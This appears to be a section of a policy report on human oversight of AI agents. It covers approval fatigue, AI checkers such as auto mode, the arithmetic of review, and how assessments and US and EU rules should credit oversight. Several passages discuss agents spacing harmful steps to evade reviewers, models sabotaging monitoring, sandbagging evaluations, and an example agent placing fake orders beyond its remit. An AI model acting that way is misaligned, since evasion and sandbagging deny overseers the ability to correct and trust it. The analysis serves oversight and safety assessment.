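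*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' $g$, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better ($g = -0.23$).

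The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. The combination outperformed both when the human was better ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). Two tasks from one set of experiments show this pattern.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying photos of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
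| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task probably know when to ignore the AI. In over 95% of the systems studied, a human saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, much as an approver does.

These experiments also predate current agents, and there were signs that the losses might be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect. But a newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds a similar pattern. Humans and AI together did better than humans alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better of the two working alone ($g = -0.35$). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also did most of the reviewing, and the researchers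 checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Neither analysis directly tests oversight, because the experiments measure average performance, while an overseer's main job is to prevent rare disasters. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, one of which would cost $1 million. A reviewer wrongly blocks 300 good actions, at a cost of $20 each, and has a 50% chance of catching the bad one. The reviewer saves $500,000 on average and the mistaken blocks cost $6,000, so the reviewer is well worth having even if the agent's average performance falls.

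Changes in how well humans plan compared with AI are a concern for overseeing dangerous planning. A reviewer who plans worse than the agent is in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews, and is poorly placed to know which of the agent's plans to reject.

### What users of agents approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve most commands. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

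Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users mostly interrupt for mundane reasons. In 32% of cases they wanted to add technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users evidently pay attention, but these data don't measure whether they would catch a harmful action.

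People seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, a human had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A more telling figure is that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

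Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the prompt for an ordinary command changed to show a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company was testing its own product and had an automatic alternative to promote. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own files. That might explain the low overall rate, but it doesn't easily explain the drop during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an outside comment on the study, Willison (2026) fully accepts that constant requests for confirmation wear people down.

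### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose an agent takes an action every six seconds and a reviewer needs ten seconds to read each one. The reviewer then needs 100 minutes to read an hour of the agent's work, and either slows the agent down, falls another 40 minutes behind every hour, or starts approving actions without reading them. Overseeing 1,200 such agents, roughly the number that exchanged messages in the July breach, would take 2,000 people reading without a break.

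Reading everything is also not enough. If a reviewer catches each harmful action with a probability of 90%, the chance of catching all of 20 harmful actions is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

The reviewer will miss at least one 88% of the time. This figure assumes the misses are independent, which is rarely quite true. A reviewer who doesn't understand a type of command will tend to miss every example of it, and a tired one will miss several in a row. Anthropic's testers had almost stopped catching anything by the fiftieth prompt, which a person approving 600 actions an hour would reach in five minutes.

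If the 20 actions all belong to one scheme and catching any of them is enough to expose it, the reviewer with a 90% catch rate would almost certainly do so. But that only works if each step looks harmful on its own.

### Why long plans are hard to approve

Suppose the cake shop's agent is trying to raise market share and asks the owner to approve four actions: looking at a rival bakery's online order form, creating 20 email addresses for testing, writing a program that fills in web forms, and scheduling the program for six o'clock on Saturday morning. The owner might well approve all four, but together they send the rival hundreds of fake orders for cakes that nobody will collect.

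The owner could in principle have seen this coming by adding up the evidence. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful, and each step the owner sees is twice as likely in a harmful plan as in a harmless one. Judged alone, any one step has only a 0.02% chance of belonging to a harmful plan, so approving it seems reasonable. But each step doubles the odds, so if the steps are independent evidence, then after $n$ of them

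$$\text{odds of harm} = \frac{2^n}{9{,}999}.$$

The chance of harm is about 9% after 10 steps and about 99% after 20. A reviewer who judges each prompt separately never estimates it at more than 0.02%.

A person will struggle to add up the evidence, because the relevant steps may be days apart, with thousands of harmless ones in between. Several employees may also share the reviewing, so that nobody sees the whole sequence. A planner that understood its overseers could deliberately space the steps out, but the problem can also arise without deception. The bakery agent, for example, may just have found an easy way to reach its target.

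### Approving only what can't be undone

One remedy is for agents to ask for approval less often. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope, with separate rules for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

Reviewing only irreversible actions could greatly reduce a reviewer's workload. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its models appear irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 600 actions an hour would take about five irreversible ones, and a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each.

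However, somebody has to decide which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise them. Some actions are only partly reversible. An agent can delete its copy of a confidential file, but anyone who has read the file will still know what it said. In the bakery example, only the last step would need approval, and the owner would see a request to run a form-filling program with no indication of its purpose.

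### Reviewing the plan as a whole

The owner could instead ask the agent for its full plan before it starts. People seem to take plans more seriously than individual permission requests, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of the permission requests. Users probably reject many of those plans because they prefer a different approach rather than over safety concerns, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans.

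However, a plan only describes what the agent intends to do. The bakery agent might write "test online ordering under realistic conditions", which is so vague that the owner could approve it without knowing what the agent will do. Long plans also change when something goes wrong, as the July agents' plans did repeatedly, and the owner would then have to approve the changes too. Requiring approval for every small change would bring back the constant prompts, while requiring it only for big changes would leave the agent to judge which ones are big.

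### Letting an AI do the checking

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most human approvals with a second AI model. That model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The company made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, so many users of this leading coding agent now approve each action only if they choose to.

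In tests on employees' real work, the checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. For an agent taking 600 actions an hour, that would be two or three false alarms an hour, few enough for a person to read properly. But the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. The company doesn't consider auto mode a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

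Adding a human check to auto mode may help very little. Auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and the testers refused only six of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too.

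An AI could also help by finding evidence and leaving the decision to the person. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether AI monitors can find important choices an agent made during a long job without telling the user, and can point to evidence the user can check. This kind of monitoring suits long plans better than judging commands one at a time, because the monitor can connect steps that are hours apart. But a user who gets used to accurate reports may stop checking the evidence, and automation bias would then apply to the monitor instead of the agent.

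People might also stay more alert if they occasionally saw the agent fail. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. An employer could plant harmless fake errors to keep reviewers watchful, but with so few cases, it is unclear how well that would work or how often it would be necessary.

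Willison would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Restricting access this way needs hardly any attention once it is in place, but it makes the agent less useful. If the bakery agent can't submit web forms, it can't place fake orders, no matter how tired the owner is, but it also can't buy flour from a supplier who only takes orders online.

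## How human oversight should count in a capability assessment

Human reviewers catch only some of an agent's harmful actions, so an assessor has to decide how much weight to give oversight and when to count it. Some assessors measure the model without supervision and count oversight later, as a safeguard. Several US laws and bills instead make the absence of oversight part of the definition of harm. Other assessors measure what people achieve with the model's help, or treat the model's ability to work without human help as the dangerous capability.

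The disagreement arises partly because a human in the loop can do very different jobs. An employee who reviews an agent's payments is there to stop mistakes. A researcher who helps a stuck agent continue makes it more capable. An attacker who approves each step of a break-in wants it to succeed.

### Measuring the model without oversight

The best argument for testing a model without human oversight is that a customer can remove an approval step in seconds without making the model any less capable. Including an approver would also limit what evaluators can learn from the test. If the approver blocks the model at the third step of a twenty-step simulated attack, evaluators don't learn whether it could have completed the remaining seventeen.

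The EU Code broadly takes this approach. Under Appendix 3.2, a provider has to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the likely misusers in each risk scenario could. Its testing also has to match the model's expected use, for instance by giving the model the same tools and scaffolding. Both requirements are minimums, so the provider would have to match the misusers, who don't need anyone's approval, even if it argued that a realistic test should include an approver because its customers approve every action.

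Oversight can count later, as a safeguard. Appendix 3.3 requires providers to test their safeguards, including against people who try to get round them, and to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their decision depends on it. The provider's report to the EU's AI Office must then compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. The decision to go ahead must also include a safety margin in case safeguards are "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

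METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates this approach in a developer's own rules, drawing mainly on the Code and partly on what existing company policies have in common. A model enters the framework's cyber-offence tier when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The definition doesn't mention human oversight. A developer whose model reaches the tier must add safeguards before releasing it, such as identity checks for customers who want its advanced cyber skills. According to METR, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think likewise first judged that their models might have reached a dangerous level of capability in biological weapons, then put safeguards in place.

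These tests are more convincing for misuse than for harm a model might do on its own. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that an assessor of misuse only has to draw out as much capability as an attacker could. The assessor can have an advantage, because a developer can provide a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. For harm a model might do on its own, there is no human attacker to match, so the assessor has to get close to the model's true limit. A model could prevent that by deliberately underperforming. Barnett and Thiergart think it is unclear how anyone could currently justify claiming to have found the limit.

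Some capabilities also can't be tested without overseers for the model to work against. One is the ability to sabotage an AI company from within, for example by disabling its monitoring or by making the next model misaligned without anyone noticing. METR's framework has a tier for models that could do this. METR says such sabotage is thought to require, roughly, high reliability on long-horizon projects, so planning ability matters most in this tier. The safeguards required for the tier include human oversight of high-stakes decisions, which the model has already shown some ability to evade.

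### Writing the absence of oversight into the law

American legislators have included oversight in the definition of "catastrophic risk". Under the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the harm must reach the same minimum scale and the model must also do one of three things. The wording comes from the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act from July 2026, the text of SB 53 in the legal database Counsel Stack, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

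| What the model does | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps with a weapon | help that isn't publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | expert-level help, with the same weapons except cyber |
| Commits a cyberattack or a serious crime | "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention" | "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
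| Evades control | of its developer or a user | of its developer or user |

There is a decent case for the oversight condition. If a person uses a model to commit extortion, the police have a suspect, and extortion is already illegal. Existing law is much less useful when a model commits extortion with nobody in charge, so it makes sense for a new law to concentrate on those cases.

TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of New York's law, which covered crimes that a model committed "without meaningful human intervention". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law uses California's definition of harm instead. That definition adds oversight and supervision, which makes the clause slightly narrower, because a company can now point to either of these, as well as intervention, to show that a person was involved. The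 FRONTIER Act leaves out "supervision", although a court might well treat that as a kind of oversight.

None of the three texts defines "meaningful". Suppose an employee has to approve 600 of an agent's actions an hour and clicks "yes" on all of them, including one that starts an attack on a payment system. The company could argue that a human approved the attack. A court would probably reject this, since otherwise the word "meaningful" would have no effect. The case is harder if the employee read every request carefully but couldn't tell what the steps would do together. The most sensible reading is that oversight is meaningful only if the overseer had a realistic chance of stopping the harm. Under that reading, neither employee's approval would take the attack outside the clause, but a developer can't be sure a court would agree.

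Companies will often be the first to decide how to count human oversight. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

Read literally, SB 53's clause on cyberattacks wouldn't apply to a hacker who directs a model through every stage of an attack on a hospital network, because the hacker is overseeing the model very closely. The law's weapons clause doesn't cover cyber weapons, and the model hasn't evaded its user's control. A court could decide that "human oversight" means oversight intended to prevent harm, but that limit isn't in the law's text. The FRONTIER Act closes much of this gap by including cyber weapons in its weapons clause.

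The clause on evading control has no oversight condition, so a developer whose model deceived a reviewer couldn't escape the definition by showing that the reviewer was diligent. The clause would be less useful against an agent whose approver clicked "yes" on everything, because the agent wouldn't need to evade anyone. Whether the definition covers that case depends on the word "meaningful". The definition still leaves a gap when a model hides nothing but a careful approver doesn't understand its plan.

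All three texts also treat a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls as a reportable incident, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The RAISE Act requires large developers to have plans that explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will circumvent oversight. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that California's requirements for these plans are identical.

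The oversight condition doesn't give developers a good reason to lower a capability rating. The FRONTIER Act's risk thresholds concern what a model is capable of, so for cyberattacks, a large developer would have to consider what the model could do unsupervised. A promise that customers will supervise the model doesn't change what it could do. The promise might help the developer argue that unsupervised use isn't foreseeable, but that argument is weak when many users already switch off approval prompts. The bill deals with safeguards separately, and an outside party would assess how well they work.

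A simpler definition could omit the oversight condition. In October 2026, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would let the government block a model over an imminent risk of harm on the same scale. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relies on a Politico report, lists three sources of that risk: a biological weapon, a model evading its developer's controls, and a cyberattack. The article mentions no oversight condition. If the draft bill has none, a cyberattack would count no matter who was directing the model, and there would be no need to define "meaningful" oversight.

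### Measuring what people achieve with the model

For misuse, an assessor can avoid the question of how to count oversight by measuring uplift, or how much better people do a task with the model than without it. One group gets the model and another gets only what is already available, such as the internet. The result includes everything people contribute, such as approving steps and helping when the model gets stuck. This measure is close to what the public cares about, and it fits Anderljung and colleagues' comparison with what people could do without the model.

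For biological and chemical weapons, METR's framework relies on uplift. Its tier covers models that significantly increase a non-expert's chance of making or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR would presume that a model has reached the tier if its scores on biology benchmarks are similar to those of the three models mentioned above, but would drop the presumption if better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, showed otherwise.

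Hong and colleagues published a trial of this kind in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks relevant to biological weapons. Of those who had the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who didn't.

This trial is the best direct evidence on the question, and it is reassuring about those models, but few participants succeeded in either group. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with the models and five without. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with the models to 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate. It would have needed about 640 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The models also date from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a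 similar trial with models from 2026.

Trials like this are slow and expensive, so their results will often be for models that are no longer the most capable. The results also depend on who takes part, since a lone attacker has more to gain from a model's help than an organisation with good planners of its own.

The bigger limitation is that uplift trials measure what people achieve when they are trying to get a result. In a loss of control, no person is trying to get the result, though the model may be. A model could give novices no useful help in a laboratory and still be good at evading its overseers.

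### Measuring how much help the model needs

An assessor worried about loss of control might therefore measure how long a model can work before it needs a person. The assessor could treat this as the capability itself, because a model that gets stuck every few hours can't run a long campaign unattended, however good its individual steps are. The Code supports this to some extent, since it lists "capabilities to operate autonomously" separately from planning. A falling need for help would also be a useful warning, because it would show up in ordinary work before anything went wrong.

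In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. It also reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed had needed human intervention. In October, OpenAI's success rate for such tasks was 35%. If that figure includes tasks where people helped, and people still helped with at least half of the successes, the agents completed at most about 18% of such tasks on their own.

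Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The index rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Humans still supervise the work that counts as led by Claude, so the index doesn't show what Claude would do without supervision.

Both companies report these figures about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Both also measure how people and models work together in practice, which isn't quite the same as how much help the models need. Researchers may step in because they are impatient or have changed their minds, so the intervention rate may overstate the need for help. They may also have given the agents only tasks suited to agents, which would make the agents look more independent than they are. To measure the need for help directly, a company could give agents a random sample of its tasks and forbid intervention.

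Even a perfect measure of an agent's independence would be a poor guide to how it could be misused. If an agent fails alone but succeeds when someone corrects it twice a day, an attacker can make those corrections. METR's framework accounts for this well in its tier for AI research. A model reaches the tier if it can complete machine-learning projects of at least eight hours half the time, or if it makes human researchers more than twice as fast, so a model that is useless alone can still qualify by speeding up researchers.

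### How much credit oversight deserves

Each of these measurements suits a different scenario, and the amount of credit for oversight changes with it.

| Scenario | What the human wants | What to measure | Credit for human approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An attacker uses the model | the attack to succeed | uplift, or the model with a skilled helper | none |
| An agent makes a harmful mistake at work | to stop it | the model alone, then with its reviewers | the reviewers' measured catch rate |
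| A model tries to escape control | to stop it | the model working against its reviewers | only what remains after evasion |

The last two rows can be compared with a simple calculation. Suppose that an agent makes a harmful attempt in a fraction $r$ of its tasks, that a share $e$ of those attempts evades review completely, and that reviewers catch a fraction $c$ of the rest. The rate at which harm gets through is

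$$r\,[\,e + (1-e)(1-c)\,].$$

Consider an agent that attempts something harmful once in every 1,000 tasks, with reviewers who catch 95% of the attempts that don't evade review. If none evade review, harm gets through once in 20,000 tasks, which is one-twentieth of the rate without reviewers. If half evade review, harm gets through about once in 1,900 tasks, and the reviewers have reduced the rate by slightly less than half.

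Better reviewers make almost no difference at that point. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% changes the result from about 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 1,980, while cutting the share that evades review from 50% to 10% would bring it to about 1 in 6,900. A company that faces evasion should spend more on making sure reviewers see everything important, and less on making them more careful with what they already see.

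A stock program's mistakes don't depend on who is watching, so $e$ is close to zero and an assessor can give a good reviewer full credit. With a model that can plan around its overseers, $e$ depends on the model's ability, so the better the model is at strategising, the less credit an assessor can give for the same reviewers. An assessor who lowered a model's rating for planning or evasion because humans would be watching would be assuming that the model can't get around them, which is the ability the test was meant to measure.

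The calculation also counts a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps, like the bakery agent's fake orders, as having evaded review, even if the agent hid nothing.

### A procedure for assessors

An assessor can combine these approaches in five steps.

1. Test the model alone, with the tools and permissions that a determined user could give it. For misuse scenarios, repeat the test with a skilled person who helps when the model gets stuck, since an attacker would do the same.
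2. Repeat the tasks with the people who will really oversee the agent, using their normal screens and working at their normal pace. A team of hand-picked experts with unlimited time would show what oversight could achieve but not what it will.
3. Plant harmful actions in the reviewers' work, because real ones are too rare to measure a catch rate. Some should be single bad commands, and others should be spread over many harmless-looking steps.
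4. State in the assessment what oversight it assumes, in terms that someone else could check.
5. Reassess when the agent's permissions or approval rules change.

Testing reviewers with planted harmful actions takes more work than it may seem. To be 95% confident that reviewers catch at least 95% of harmful actions, an assessor needs to plant 59 and the reviewers need to catch them all. They also have to be rare, because reviewers are more alert when they have just seen something go wrong. If one is planted per 1,000 ordinary actions, the reviewers would have to read about 59,000 actions. At ten seconds each, that would take one person about 20 working days. This is within reason, since the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but few companies are likely to do it unless they are told to.

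Planted actions written by people show how well reviewers catch harmful actions that people think of. To estimate how often a model could evade the reviewers, the assessor should also instruct the model to get harmful actions past them, in a setting where those actions can't do damage. METR's framework includes exercises of this kind, called control evaluations, for models that could commit sabotage. As in any test for evasion, the model might hold back, so the result is a minimum for $e$, and the assessor should assume that the true value is somewhat higher.

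The statement of assumptions follows a proposal by Barnett and Thiergart, who want developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations and outside experts to review them. They think regulators should be able to halt development if a developer can't adequately justify an assumption. Their list includes the assumptions that assessors have thought of every threat and drawn out the model's full capability. Human oversight isn't on the list but should be, because it is at least as likely to fail as those assumptions. "A human reviews the agent's actions" would be too vague to check. A useful statement might be that one person reviews no more than 30 actions an hour, sees the full record of the agent's work, and can stop it within a minute.

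Such a statement also shows when the assessment has expired. The Code requires a provider to list the foreseeable conditions in which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold, and to update its report if one of them occurs. Other grounds for an update include new tools, more computing power and material changes in how people use the model. If the provider makes the change, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The FRONTIER Act's similar concept of "substantial modification" covers significant changes in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature.

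Neither rule deals well with a customer who turns off an approval step without telling the provider. The provider may never find out, so it shouldn't count approvals that it can't enforce. It could make some approvals impossible to turn off, or monitor how many customers have turned them off and count only those still in use.

### A stock-ordering agent and a general-purpose agent

For the cake shop's ordering program, the procedure takes an afternoon. Tested alone, the program might place an absurdly large order on one night in 1,000, or about once every three years. If the manager who approves the orders catches 95% of these, one will get through about every 55 years. The program can't predict what the manager will check, so the assessor should give the manager's checks full credit. The assessor could plant a few absurd orders to see whether the manager is still reading them, but a cap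 of 150 cakes would cost less and wouldn't depend on the manager's attention. If the shop removed both the manager and the cap, it should reassess the program, though only the shop's own money would be at risk.

Suppose instead that the assessor is looking at a general-purpose agent that customers use for a million tasks a day. If one task in 1,000 involved a harmful attempt (an invented figure), there would be 1,000 attempts a day. Reviewers who caught 95% of them would miss 50. If half the attempts evaded review and reviewers caught 95% of the rest, about 525 would get through. Most of these might be trivial, such as a deleted file. But a rate that is acceptable for a cake shop can be too high for a model provider, and the provider can't rely on customers to notice the attempts that get through.

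Tests of the agent alone would have to cover the scenarios that could do severe harm, such as planning and carrying out an intrusion from start to finish. When assessing the risk from attackers who use the model, the provider should give no credit for human approval, but it can give some for its own monitoring and identity checks. For mistakes in ordinary use, it could credit the approvals that its product enforces, based on the measured share of mistakes they catch. For the model's attempts to evade control, it should credit only reviewers who have remained effective when the model did its best to get past them.

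A customer's assessment can give more weight to human oversight than the provider's, because the customer knows more about its own oversight. For example, a bank might use the agent only to draft letters, give it no access to payments, and have a clerk read each letter. The bank can reasonably conclude that its use of the model is safe, but the model's capability rating would stay the same.

### Whether tests without oversight exaggerate the danger

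A developer could object that nobody will use the model as tested. Engineers don't judge a car's safety by driving it without brakes. A test without oversight, safety training or access limits evaluates a product that doesn't exist, and its results could frighten the public and lead regulators to delay useful models.

The objection is partly right. If companies published only the figure of one harmful attempt per 1,000 tasks, readers would overestimate the risk twentyfold if reviewers really do catch 95% of all attempts. Companies would also have less reason to invest in good oversight if it never improved their results. The objection is entirely right about the cake shop, where testing the program without its cap would reveal nothing that matters to public safety.

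The remedy is to publish both figures, as the Code requires in the provider's report to the AI Office. The test without oversight shows what the safeguards have to contain, and the test with oversight shows how well they contain it. A developer with excellent reviewers can then show a large difference between the two. Publishing only the figure with oversight would be worse than publishing only the one without it in the case that matters most, when attempts evade review. If half of them did, readers who saw only "1 in 20,000" would underestimate the risk more than tenfold and could not tell.

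The comparison between human oversight and a car's brakes is also imperfect. Drivers hardly ever remove their brakes, but many users of coding agents turn off approval prompts because they find them annoying. Someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's reviewers. Testing a model without human help can even understate the danger, because an attacker who corrects its mistakes may achieve more than the model did in the test.

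The objection is strongest where a developer runs the model only on its own computers, enforces approvals that customers can't turn off, and has tested its reviewers against the model's attempts to evade them. An assessor should then be willing to lower the risk estimate a great deal, but should not change the capability rating.
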